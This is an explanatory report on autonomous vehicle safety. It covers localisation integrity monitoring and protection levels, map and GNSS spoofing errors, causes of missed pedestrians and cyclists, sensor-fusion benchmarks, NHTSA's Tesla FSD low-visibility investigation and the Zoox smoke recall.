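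### How a car can bound an error it cannot measure

On a test track, engineers can compare the car's estimate of its position with a more accurate reference. On an ordinary drive the car has no such reference, so it cannot measure its own position error. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* that a monitor has to infer the risk indirectly, for example from the uncertainty the software reports, disagreements between measurements, and assumptions about which faults occur and how often.

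The monitor uses this evidence to calculate a protection level, a running estimate of the largest error the position could plausibly have. It compares this with the alert limit, the largest protection level at which the car may keep driving normally. The bounds of 0.57 and 0.29 metres are alert limits. Integrity risk is the probability that the true error exceeds the protection level without a timely warning. The time allowed for a warning must also be specified, because a car at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres in three seconds.

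Engineers check a monitor with a Stanford diagram, which plots the protection level against the true error from a test drive. A diagonal line marks where the two are equal. The invented examples below use an alert limit of 0.29 metres.

| True error | Protection level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 m | 0.20 m | Normal operation |
| 0.08 m | 0.60 m | Unavailable: the car must restrict its driving although its position is good |
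| 0.24 m | 0.20 m | Misleading: the protection level is too low, but the error is still tolerable |
| 0.50 m | 0.20 m | Hazardously misleading: the error is dangerous and there is no warning |

A monitor could avoid the last outcome by always reporting a protection level of 100 metres, but the car would never drive. Availability, the share of time for which the protection level stays within the alert limit, shows how much the monitor's caution restricts driving.

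*Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), a paper on positioning in road tunnels, defines three operating states. The system is nominal if the protection level is within the alert limit and all checks pass, degraded if the protection level exceeds the limit or the sensors pick up too little information, and in fallback if the protection level is no longer a valid bound on the position error. The paper also cautions against claiming integrity without evidence of how often the bound holds, how often the system wrongly reports that it is safe, and how quickly it gives a warning.

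### Monitoring methods and what they achieve

The oldest method tests residuals, the differences between the actual satellite or landmark measurements and what they should have been at the estimated position. The software squares these differences, weights each by the expected noise and adds them up. If the total is improbably large, at least one measurement must be wrong, so the software drops the worst and tries again. The test works well when one measurement disagrees with ten good ones, but if reflections corrupt several signals at once, the software may discard a good measurement.

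A second method, solution separation, recalculates the position with some of the measurements left out. Suppose the full solution and the one without satellite 11 differ by 9 metres when noise would explain only 3. The monitor then gives a warning. If the difference stays below the threshold, satellite 11 may still have a fault too small to detect, and the protection level must cover that possibility. The monitor therefore looks for the smallest protection level PL at which the total risk fits the budget:

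risk = 2Q((PL − b₀) / σ₀) + Σ pₘ Q((PL − Tₘ − bₘ) / σₘ)

Q is the probability that a Gaussian error exceeds the given number of standard deviations. The first term covers normal operation, with standard deviation σ₀ and an allowance b₀ for constant errors. Each further term covers one fault m, with probability pₘ. σₘ and bₘ are the same quantities for the position calculated without the suspect measurements, and Tₘ is how far that position can differ from the one using all measurements without triggering a warning. Raising PL lowers every term.

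*Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to combined satellite and inertial positioning on two drives in Hong Kong. On the more open route, the monitor checked an average of about 170 hypotheses each second, covering faults in single satellites, whole satellite systems and pairs of either.

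| | Open route | Deep urban route |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 21.8 km | 4.5 km |
| Largest horizontal error | 11.7 m | 56.5 m |
| Mean horizontal protection level | 12.9 m | 26.0 m |
| Horizontal availability at a 15 m alert limit | 87.7% | 20.8% |
| Effectively independent samples | 24 | 44 |

No error exceeded a valid protection level on either route. On the urban route, though, the new monitor was available only about a fifth of the time, even with an alert limit more than fifty times the one for local streets. A conventional monitor using satellites alone had a mean protection level of 193 metres there and was never available. These drives show how much availability a car can lose when its error bounds are reliable. Hu and colleagues did not use the correction services that can bring satellite errors down to centimetres, so a robotaxi that uses them might do better.

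The perfect record is weaker evidence than the number of readings suggests, because position errors change slowly and the more than 1,200 readings on each route amounted to only a few dozen independent ones. If a bound holds in all of n independent samples, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence, which is 7 per cent for 44 samples. The monitor's permitted failure rate was 10⁻⁷, and confirming it would take 30 million independent samples. At the urban route's rate of one every 28 seconds, a single car would have to drive continuously for about 27 years to collect them.

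The errors were also much larger than the software's own model predicted. On the open route, 79 per cent of horizontal errors exceeded three times the standard deviation that the software reported, compared with 0.27 per cent for a Gaussian distribution. Most of this came from a steady offset of about 7 metres to the north, which Hu and colleagues tentatively attribute to signal delays in the upper atmosphere. On one occasion, the error was 2 centimetres larger than a bound calculated from the reported uncertainty alone. At that moment, the full protection level exceeded the error by 44 centimetres, hardly more than the possible error in the reference position.

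Hu and colleagues also added artificial faults to the recorded data. The first checks screened out a sudden 60-metre error in one satellite. A set of inconsistent errors across the GPS satellites took six seconds to trigger the first warning, and a car at 50 km/h travels 83 metres in that time. The protection levels still bounded the position error during those seconds, but they exceeded 10 metres, which makes them useless for steering within a lane. The method also has a known gap. Leaving out only the latest measurement does not remove a fault that began several seconds earlier, because that fault has already affected the inertial part of the solution.

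Overbounding deals with uncertain tails by replacing the real error distribution with a simpler one, usually Gaussian, that is wide enough to overstate the probability of large errors. This simplifies the mathematics, but Yan and colleagues note that for heavy-tailed errors it inflates protection levels and reduces availability. In the invented example above, where errors have a standard deviation of 50 centimetres for 0.1 per cent of the time, a bound that holds for all but one error in 100 million has to be at least 2.2 metres. The car's monitor could never confirm that it was in its lane, even though the car would be within 10 centimetres of its true position 95 per cent of the time.

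The obvious remedy is to detect the bad 0.1 per cent when it happens, and researchers are extending protection levels to the sensors that robotaxis mainly use for localisation. *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry with On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level* (2026) describes a lidar system that represents each source of uncertainty as an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that should contain the error, and adds the ellipsoids together to bound the total error. One ellipsoid accounts for rotation of the map, whose effect grows with distance. A rotation of a tenth of a degree displaces a point 100 metres from the map's origin by 17 centimetres. The paper calls its bounds deterministic because they contain the total error whenever every ellipsoid contains its own part of it. The bounds are only as reliable as the ellipsoids, and the method calibrates some of its terms by random sampling.

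*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) addresses the same problem for cameras. One approach is to train a neural network to predict the likely error from the current image, using drives where the true position is known. The network could learn that glare or an empty road makes the estimate unreliable, which no fixed formula captures well. But it has to learn the size of rare errors from few examples, and it may underestimate the error in a scene unlike its training data, where the warning matters most.

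### What makes the position wrong

A satellite signal that reflects off a tall building takes a longer path, so the receiver overestimates the distance to that satellite. On the deep urban route in Hong Kong, 35 or 36 satellites were high enough above the horizon to use, but buildings hid nearly 70 per cent of the sky, and the software could use an average of fewer than 12 distance measurements at a time. Open roads are much easier. *Developments in Modern GNSS and Its Impact on Autonomous Vehicle Architectures* (Joubert, Reid and Noble, 2020) reports a drive of 1,312 kilometres, mostly on highways, with a satellite system that used Swift Navigation's correction service. The system provided a position 95 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent of position errors were within 0.35 metres. That is accurate enough to identify the lane, but not to steer within one on a local street. Swift was testing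 its own product, and two of the paper's three authors worked there.

Lidar has nearly the opposite weakness. It works well between buildings, where the software has plenty of walls and corners to match, and poorly on an open highway with few distinct features. Between two long, smooth barriers, a scan fixes the car's sideways position but fits the map almost equally well at any point along the road. Repetitive surroundings can be worse. If identical pillars stand every 5 metres, the software may settle on a match that is exactly 5 metres out. Because the scan still fits tightly, a protection level calculated only from the tightness of the fit would be a few centimetres. A monitor has to account explicitly for the possibility that the software matched the wrong pillar.

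Weather affects cameras and lidar at the same time. Reid, Chan and colleagues cite findings that rain, fog and snow can shorten lidar's detection range by a quarter, and note that about 70 per cent of American roads are in snowy regions. Snow can cover lane markings and kerbs, and snowbanks add surfaces that are not on the map. Satellite signals pass through rain, fog and snow, so they are a useful cross-check. Reid, Neish and Manning describe how ISO 26262 lets engineers meet its strictest level with two independent systems that each meet a lower one. A lidar matcher and a camera matcher that use the same outdated map are not fully independent. They may agree on a wrong answer, and software that treats their agreement as independent confirmation will report a smaller error than it should.

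An outdated map can cause two kinds of error. First, faded markings or a missing wall can make the car's sensor data match the map poorly, which a residual test may detect. Wijaya and colleagues cite research in which accurate map matching depended most on how closely the map's overall layout resembled the scene, and less on the positional accuracy of individual map elements. Second, roadworks can make the map wrong about where the lane is. If workers shift a lane sideways by a metre but the surrounding buildings stay the same, the car can match the buildings, estimate its position correctly and report a small protection level while the planner follows a lane that is no longer there. The protection level covers only the car's position on the map, so the car has to detect cones and temporary markings as it drives to catch mistakes in the map itself.

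A new map also contains errors. Wijaya and colleagues say that the industry generally expects a high-definition map to be accurate to 10 to 20 centimetres, although they know of no official standard. Reid, Neish and Manning divide the error allowance equally between map and localisation, so on local streets each must be accurate to within 8 centimetres 95% of the time. Many maps that meet the industry's expectation would therefore miss this requirement. If the whole map is shifted by the same amount, the error cancels out when the car locates itself by matching that map, because its estimated position shifts with the lanes. The error matters when the car uses satellites to place itself on the map, and in that case even ground movement matters. Joubert and colleagues put this movement at up to 10 centimetres a year on the Californian coast, enough to use up the local-street bound in three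 years if nobody corrects for it.

Satellite signals can be deliberately jammed or spoofed. Jamming drowns out the signals, and the receiver usually loses its position altogether. Spoofing supplies counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a false position. Reid, Chan and colleagues report more than 50,000 disruptions in Europe between 2016 and 2018. They also describe a suspected spoofing incident at the 2019 Geneva Motor Show, where cars from several manufacturers gave their location as Buckingham, England, and the year as 2036. Also in 2019, researchers at the security company Regulus Cyber staged an attack on two Tesla models that made Autopilot, a driver assistance feature, behave unsafely.

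Spoofing undermines residual tests, because counterfeit signals can be consistent with one another. It also breaks the assumption that faults occur at random and mostly one or two at a time. The best protection is to compare the satellite position with measurements that the attacker does not control. If the satellite position suddenly jumps 3 metres to the left but neither the inertial sensors nor the lidar detects a move, the software should stop using the satellites. A slow drift is harder to detect this way, but a good lidar match to the map will still reveal it.

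### What a position error does to people nearby

The man at the zebra crossing is 40 metres ahead of the robotaxi. To place him on the map, the software starts at the car's estimated position and moves the measured distance in the measured direction, rotated by the car's estimated heading. The error in his mapped position is therefore roughly the car's position error plus the product of his distance from the car and the heading error in radians.

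At 40 metres, a heading error of half a degree shifts a pedestrian's position on the map sideways by 35 centimetres. With a position error of 29 centimetres as well, the pedestrian could appear 64 centimetres from the true position, even though the car meets every requirement for local streets. At the freeway limit of 1.5 degrees, the heading error alone causes a shift of more than a metre. Reid and colleagues derived their limits to keep a car less than 6 metres long inside its lane, and those limits are too loose for judging from a map whether somebody 40 metres away is standing on the kerb or in the road. The shift from a half-degree heading error shrinks to 9 centimetres at 10 metres, but a car travelling at 50 km/h cannot stop in that distance, so it has to judge earlier.

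An error of half a metre along the road shifts the car's estimate of where the crossing and its stop line are. The car may stop with its bumper over the line, which is rarely dangerous. The effect on prediction could be more serious. If the man stands 30 centimetres inside the edge of the crossing, the software may place him 20 centimetres outside it. A predictor that, like Uber's, assigns the goal of crossing only to pedestrians at a crosswalk could then treat him as not about to cross. Engineers can reduce the danger by making the predicted probability of crossing change gradually near the edge of the crosswalk.

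Sideways errors also move the car itself. Suppose a car 2.1 metres wide drives in the centre of a 3.0-metre lane, with a cycle lane 1.5 metres wide on its right. A cyclist with 60-centimetre handlebars rides in the middle of the cycle lane, which leaves 90 centimetres between them and the car. If the software estimates that the car is half a metre further left than it really is, it will steer half a metre to the right to centre the car. The car's side then extends 5 centimetres into the cycle lane, and the gap shrinks to 40 centimetres.

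The live sensors still measure that gap correctly. A collision depends on where the cyclist is relative to the car. An error in the car's position on the map shifts both by the same amount, so it cancels out when the software subtracts one position from the other. A planner that checks the measured gap will slow down or move away, even though it has both in the wrong place on the map. The same is true for the man at the crossing.

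This protection holds only if the software keeps its relative measurements separate from the map. Some designs could discard objects that appear well off the road, to save computing time and avoid false detections, and a position error might then remove a real pedestrian at the kerb. Software that calculates speeds from positions on the map can also get those speeds wrong. If the position estimate jumps by half a metre between two frames a tenth of a second apart, a man standing still will appear to move at 5 metres per second. Engineers can avoid this by tracking people in a coordinate frame that follows the car's measured motion and is unaffected by sudden map corrections.

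Relative measurement also cannot help with people the sensors have not yet detected. A map lets the car slow down for a crossing behind a parked van before anybody comes into view, but if the car has the crossing's position wrong, it will slow down too late or in the wrong place.

The car needs a fallback for when the protection level exceeds the alert limit. Joubert and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most Level 4 systems could not operate without localisation, and that losing it often triggered an emergency stop. Stopping prevents the car from driving on without a reliable position, but it may leave the car across a crossing or in a cycle lane, where people have to walk or ride around it into traffic. A better fallback is to slow down, follow the kerbs and markings that the sensors pick up, and still brake for anyone they detect.

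## Why do detectors miss pedestrians and cyclists?

A car with a poor position estimate can still brake for a man on a crossing if its sensors register him and its software recognises him. Sometimes too little light or too few laser echoes reach the sensors. At other times a human could recognise the person in the measurements, but the software misses them because they differ too much from the people in its training data.

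### How a person shrinks with distance

The height of a person in a camera image, in pixels, is

h = f × H / Z

Here H is the person's real height, Z is the distance and f is the focal length in pixels. A camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view has an f of about 1,663, so an adult 1.7 metres tall at 40 metres is 71 pixels high. Doubling the distance halves the person's height and width in the image, so they cover a quarter as many pixels. The number of lidar echoes also falls to a quarter. The table is for a person half a metre wide and lidar beams 0.1 degrees apart horizontally and 0.2 degrees apart vertically.

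| Distance | Adult's height | Pixels on adult | Height of a 1.1 m child | Lidar echoes from adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 141 px | 5,900 | 91 px | 349 |
| 40 m | 71 px | 1,500 | 46 px | 87 |
| 80 m | 35 px | 370 | 23 px | 22 |
| 150 m | 19 px | 100 | 12 px | 6 |

A 120-degree lens covers more of the street, but with the same number of pixels, the adult at 40 metres is only 24 pixels high. Software may also shrink images to save computing time. Cutting the width from 1,920 to 640 pixels would leave the adult at 80 metres only 12 pixels high.

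At city speeds, distance alone should rarely cause a dangerous miss. A car travelling at 50 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 21 metres, and at that range the adult is 135 pixels high. At 100 km/h the car needs 69 metres to stop, and at that distance the adult is 41 pixels high and returns about 29 lidar echoes. That is still workable in clear daylight, but it leaves much less margin for darkness, fog or an obstruction.

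### Hidden people and people in groups

A parked car 1.5 metres high can hide a small child completely and leave only the top 20 centimetres of an adult visible, which is 8 pixels at 40 metres. A detector trained mainly on whole bodies may give an isolated head a low score. Lowering the score threshold would recover some of these people but also produce false detections from headrests and litter bins. Lidar, similarly, picks up little of a bicycle. At 40 metres, the beams in the example are 7 centimetres apart, so most pass either side of a 3-centimetre frame tube, and the echoes come mainly from the rider.

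People in a crowd hide one another, and a common processing step can make this worse. Many detectors produce several overlapping boxes for each person, keep the one with the highest score and delete any others that overlap it heavily. Suppose two people are almost in line with the camera, and their boxes are each 50 centimetres wide and offset by 15 centimetres. The boxes share 35 of the 65 centimetres they cover together, or 54 per cent. Software that treats any overlap above 50 per cent as a duplicate will delete the second person's box. This does little harm while the two stay together, because the car brakes for the first, but it becomes dangerous if the second is a child who runs ahead.

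### Darkness, glare and weather

Light arrives as individual photons, and their number varies randomly by about the square root of the average, so cutting the light to a quarter halves the signal-to-noise ratio. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs the image. If the car turns at 20 degrees per second, a 20-millisecond exposure smears each point across 12 pixels, more than half the width of an adult at 40 metres. Direct sun drives some pixels to their maximum value, and light scattered by the lens and a dirty windscreen brightens the rest, which reduces the contrast between a person and the background.

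In fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance. If visibility is V metres, meaning the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains, the share left at distance d is roughly e^(−3d/V). With 100 metres of visibility, a pedestrian 40 metres away has about 30 per cent of the contrast left. Lidar does not need daylight, but its pulse crosses the fog twice, so the pedestrian's echo has only about 9 per cent of its clear-air strength. Droplets near the sensor also return echoes.

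Dirt, raindrops and fog on cameras also significantly degraded detection in earlier experiments cited by *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025). Those experiments indicated that lidar and radar are useful supplements. Rain delays detection and also lengthens the stopping distance, which means the car has to detect people earlier.

### People who are rare in the training data

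Training reduces a network's average error, and rare groups have little effect on that average. If 100 of the 100,000 pedestrians in a dataset use wheelchairs, a detector that misses all of them loses only 0.1 percentage points of recall. The shortage of examples also makes the weakness hard to measure. If a test set contains 20 wheelchair users and the detector finds them all, its true miss rate for wheelchair users could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

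Crouching, crawling and lying down are also rare, and they change a person's outline. Someone lying in the road may be 30 centimetres high and nearly two metres long, which at 40 metres is a strip 12 pixels high in the camera image. The Cruise robotaxi's software, for example, never classified the legs of the woman trapped under the car.

A person pushing a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist, so a detector may split its confidence between the two labels. Suppose it assigns 0.45 to "pedestrian", 0.40 to "cyclist" and 0.15 to "nothing there". If each label has a threshold of 0.6, the detector reports nobody, even though its combined confidence that somebody is there is 0.85. The remedy is to decide whether something is present before deciding what it is. Uber's software had a related problem in Tempe, where it kept changing the label.

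Detectors may miss some groups of people more often than others. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), by Li and colleagues, tested eight research pedestrian detectors on four datasets, with labels for gender, age and skin tone. The detectors were significantly worse at finding children, and at night their performance differed significantly by gender. Overall, they performed about equally well for light-skinned and dark-skinned people.

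That last result differs from the paper's first version, which reported in August 2023 that detection was about 7.5 percentage points less accurate for dark-skinned people. News coverage spread that figure widely, but the current version supersedes it. Even so, accuracy that is balanced overall can still differ by skin tone for particular detectors or lighting. The current version keeps the finding about children, which their smaller size in the image may partly explain. Comparing children and adults of equal pixel height would show how much of the gap comes from size and how much from rarity in the training data.

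These detectors use only camera images. A robotaxi such as Waymo's also uses lidar and radar, tracks people over many frames and learns from the company's own data, so the measured gaps may not apply to it. But a child still takes up fewer pixels and reflects fewer laser pulses than an adult, so developers of any such system have reason to test separately how well it detects children.

### An experiment with fog, darkness and obstructions

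Several of these causes often occur together. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American measurement agency, studied such combinations in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They used a stop sign as the target, so the experiment does not cover posture or clothing, but fog and obstructions degrade images of signs and people in much the same way.

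In simulation, a car approached the sign at 48 km/h while five camera-based detectors processed its images. All five were trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. Each gave a probability that a stop sign was present, and the team set any value below 0.20 to zero. The team used the average of the five values to measure confidence and their standard deviation to measure disagreement. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, and then stay at or above that level. This is demanding because if one detector misses the sign, the other four must average 0.94.

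The stopping distance in metres comes from a simple formula:

d = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. With a one-second reaction, the car needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). The team used the dry-road distance of 25.55 metres in every simulation, including those with rain, so it judged rainy scenes too leniently.

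The first 972 scenarios combined three settings each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four levels of obstruction. Another 1,056 used harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction, including deliberate alterations to the sign. Many scenarios passed, but Vassilev and colleagues chose the following cases to illustrate failures.

| Conditions | Average at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reached 0.75 and stayed there |
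|---|---|---|
| Clear day, parked ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 0 | About 13.5 m |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | About 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Rainy day, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Heavy rain and fog, low sun, tree partly hiding the sign | 0.70 | About 8 m |

Among the weather settings, fog and sun height had the largest effects. The "low sun" result mostly reflects darkness, because the lowest setting in the first set put the sun 10 degrees below the horizon. The poor result in a later scenario with the same angle was attributed to glare, which is hard to reconcile with the sun having already set. Distance mattered throughout, but confidence did not always rise as the car approached. On the rainy night, average confidence rose to 0.68 at about 16.5 metres, then fell to 0.55 three metres later.

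Two short drives with a real car and a human driver produced similar behaviour when a person stood partly in front of the sign. At 10 mph, the average stayed high from 28 metres, then dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 at around 10 metres before recovering. At 25 mph, it stayed close to zero until the car was inside its 19-metre stopping distance.

On the faster drive, all five detectors missed the sign. Engineers sometimes use disagreement between models as a warning of unreliable perception, but this method doesn't work when every model misses the same object, because the standard deviation is then as small as when all of them are right.

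Simulated fog and rain are simpler than real weather, as Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge, and two real drives can confirm the pattern but not its size. A robotaxi would also have other sensors and would track the sign between frames. The distances in the table therefore can't be used to estimate how late a robotaxi would react.

### What corruption benchmarks measure

A corruption benchmark takes a dataset recorded mostly in good conditions, adds artificial fog, snow or sensor faults, and compares detectors' performance before and after. The most common metric, mean average precision (mAP), combines precision and recall over many thresholds and then averages across object types, with 100 as a perfect score.

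The nuScenes-C benchmark applies 20 types of corruption to nuScenes, a public set of camera and lidar recordings. *MambaFusion* (2026) presents a camera-lidar detector of the same name and compares it with earlier designs, including RoboFusion, which also combines camera and lidar data.

| Simulated weather | Better of two camera-only detectors | Better of two lidar-only detectors | Three other fused detectors | RoboFusion | MambaFusion |
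|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 52.7 to 63.3 | 67.1 | 65.2 |
| Rain | 25.0 | 56.1 | 58.4 to 66.1 | 67.6 | 69.3 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 53.2 to 54.1 | 67.0 | 66.5 |

Camera-only detectors do worse on nuScenes in clear weather too, so weather explains only part of their deficit. Still, a score of 5.7 in snow means detection has nearly failed. Adding a camera to lidar usually helps, but one fused detector scored 52.7 in snow, below the better lidar-only design. Bad images can evidently worsen a detector's results even when its lidar data is usable.

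*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) trained detectors on clean nuScenes data and tested them on corrupted data. All the models lost much more accuracy when the lidar data was corrupted than when the images were. A car with both cameras and lidar can therefore depend heavily on one of them.

How testers corrupt the data also affects the result. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) uses eight corruptions at three levels of severity. Its camera tests degrade all six images and leave the lidar data clean, while its lidar tests degrade only the lidar data. This imitates a broken or dirty sensor fairly well, but real fog affects both sensors at once. MambaFusion trails RoboFusion in snow, which its paper attributes to simultaneous damage to both sensors.

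Tests on real weather use less data than tests on simulated weather. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) tests a method for cleaning up degraded data on rain, fog and strong sunlight, each at five levels of severity. These are three of the 27 corruption types in the KITTI-C benchmark. The paper also tests the method on 442 samples of real fog. Averaging results over all object types can also hide missed cyclists, because good results on cars and lorries can offset them.

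### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

The best-documented visibility problem on public roads involves a driver-assistance system, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). On 28 November 2023, a Model Y with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into this crash and three others, all of which happened after Teslas entered areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) estimates that the investigation covers about 2.4 million vehicles.

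The agency had identified nine crashes by the time it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. NHTSA (2026) now estimates that the case covers 3,203,754 vehicles. The alleged defect is in what the agency calls degradation detection, software that should detect when the cameras can no longer provide adequate images and warn the driver. It serves the same purpose for perception as the monitor that checks a position estimate does for localisation.

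According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD did not detect the conditions impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

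On 2 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) sent Tesla 24 further requests, with replies due by 12 August. The agency asked for everything connected with an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Finally, it asked what Tesla changed to reduce phantom braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes increased the number of misses.

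An engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, but it is not a finding of a defect. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after a crash on 13 October 2026, describes the investigation as still under way.

The case does not cover Tesla's driverless Robotaxi service. According to the release notes for FSD version 15, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), FSD and Robotaxi share a vision encoder, the part of the network that processes images. A driverless car has no attentive driver to take over when a camera is blinded, so it needs a reliable way to detect the problem and slow down.

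### Cameras alone or several sensors

Musk's claim that conflicting sensors make a car less safe has some support in the snow results, where one fused detector did worse than lidar alone. Accepting every detection from every sensor would also combine their false detections. Tesla can also point to progress without radar. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* counts 45 sudden-braking incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 by the time NHTSA closed a separate inquiry. Complaints had risen when Tesla switched to cameras alone in 2021, but publicity about a recall that year may have contributed.

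Tesla also says "direct photon counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. Working from raw sensor readings can plausibly preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it cannot restore detail where the sensor has reached its maximum or recover light that fog has scattered. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the feature or which cars had it. In the release notes for version 15, Tesla claims "25x better handling of safety critical cases", but no published test lets outsiders check the figure.

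Supporters of using several sensors argue that each type fails for different physical reasons. If a camera and a lidar each miss 3 pedestrians in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person only 9 times in 10,000. But distance, fog and obstructions impair both sensors. If two of the three people each sensor misses are the same, both will miss 200 people in 10,000. Extra sensors help most where their weaknesses differ, as with lidar in the dark or radar in dust.

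Radar could have supplied independent measurements in all three conditions in the Tesla investigation. But Tesla's older radar might not have saved the pedestrian, since it gave a coarse picture and people reflect radio waves weakly. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us* points out that the contents of "Radar Saves Us" are not public and that its title proves nothing. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), citing an Electrek report, says that Musk privately conceded that high-resolution radar with cameras would beat cameras alone, but thought no suitable radar existed. If this second-hand account is accurate, it narrows the dispute to whether today's radar is good enough.

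On balance, the physics and the benchmarks favour using several types of sensor over cameras alone in poor visibility. The benchmarks cannot show how large the advantage is on the road, because Tesla trains its network on far more data than the camera-only research detectors had.

### Remedies and their measured effects

Results for fused detectors are encouraging. MambaFusion scores 74.9 on clean data and averages 68.5 across the corruptions, a loss of 8.5 per cent. In fog, MambaFusion and RoboFusion score more than 12 points higher than the other fused detectors. Developers can prepare a network for a failed sensor by randomly removing the camera or lidar input during training, so that it learns not to depend on either. *SARFusion* (2026) instead keeps separate camera, lidar and fused branches and chooses between them for each object. This makes sense because low sun may spoil only one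 side of an image. *SARFusion* reports consistent gains in snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight.

Imaging radar, also called 4D radar, adds height to ordinary radar's measurements, and its denser picture makes it easier to separate a person from a parked car. *RAF* (2026) combines it with camera and lidar and weights each sensor by its reliability. A test of the radar's own contribution has to run the same detector with and without the radar in real bad weather and count the pedestrians missed each time.

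A thermal camera detects the infrared radiation that warm objects emit, so it needs no headlights, and low sun does not dazzle it the way it dazzles an ordinary camera. A bare face at about 33°C stands out against a road at 5°C. On a summer evening the road may be as warm as the face, and the contrast can vanish, so results from cold nights are a poor guide to performance on hot ones. A thick coat also hides body heat, because its outer surface stays close to air temperature. Ordinary windscreen glass blocks the wavelengths involved, so the camera has to be mounted outside, where it needs cleaning.

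Developers can address rarity by collecting more images of wheelchair users, children or people pushing bicycles, or by giving existing ones more weight in training. Where real images are scarce, they can generate synthetic ones, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that this can worsen performance on real roads. A fair test uses people who appear in neither the old nor the new training data, and it needs enough of them. With 300 wheelchair users, a fall in misses from 30 to 12 would be too large to put down to chance, but with 20, the same improvement would be a fall from two misses to about one, which could easily be luck.

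## What happens when the car meets something its training did not include?

Extra images of wheelchair users help a detector to recognise wheelchair users, but they do little to help it recognise a sofa that has fallen off a lorry if nobody collected pictures of sofas on roads. Engineers call a scene or object unlike those in the training data an out-of-distribution input. Ideally, the software would detect such inputs and drive more cautiously.

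### Why an unfamiliar object gets a confident label

A classifier with a fixed list of classes calculates a raw score z for each class, then usually converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

These probabilities always add up to 1, so the classifier cannot label an object "none of these". Suppose the classes are car, pedestrian and cyclist. A parked car scores 6, 2 and 1, which softmax converts to a 97.6 per cent probability of "car". The sofa resembles none of the three and scores only 2, −2 and −3, but the gaps between its scores are the same, so it also gets 97.6 per cent for "car". In many common networks, scores grow roughly in proportion once an input lies far enough from the training data. Doubling the sofa's scores would raise the probability to 99.96 per cent, so the inputs least like the training data can get the most confident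 labels.

A robotaxi that mistakes a sofa in the road for a car will at least avoid it, so labelling the sofa "background" is the more dangerous error. Training images contain many unlabelled objects, and the detector learns to treat them all as background. Some detectors score each class separately, so they don't have to choose one, but the sofa may then score below the threshold for every class and go unreported.

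Low softmax confidence is therefore a poor alarm. An alarm that went off whenever the top probability fell below 70 per cent would miss the sofa but go off for a real pedestrian who was small and blurred. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) note in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* that networks can even assign high confidence to physically impossible results, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air.

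### Objects, conditions and combinations

The sofa is a new object in an otherwise ordinary street, whereas a new condition, such as thick smoke, changes how everything in view looks. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi came upon heavy smoke that hid a fire scene. Crews were still working there and had not put out cones. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. Zoox gives this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), where it describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke".

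Zoox filed the recall with NHTSA on 8 July and updated the software on all 105 affected vehicles a week later. The company found no other event of this kind, but this is weak evidence that such events are rare because the fleet is so small. NHTSA had recently called on robotaxi companies to improve how their cars respond to emergencies, according to *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke* (Campbell, 2026).

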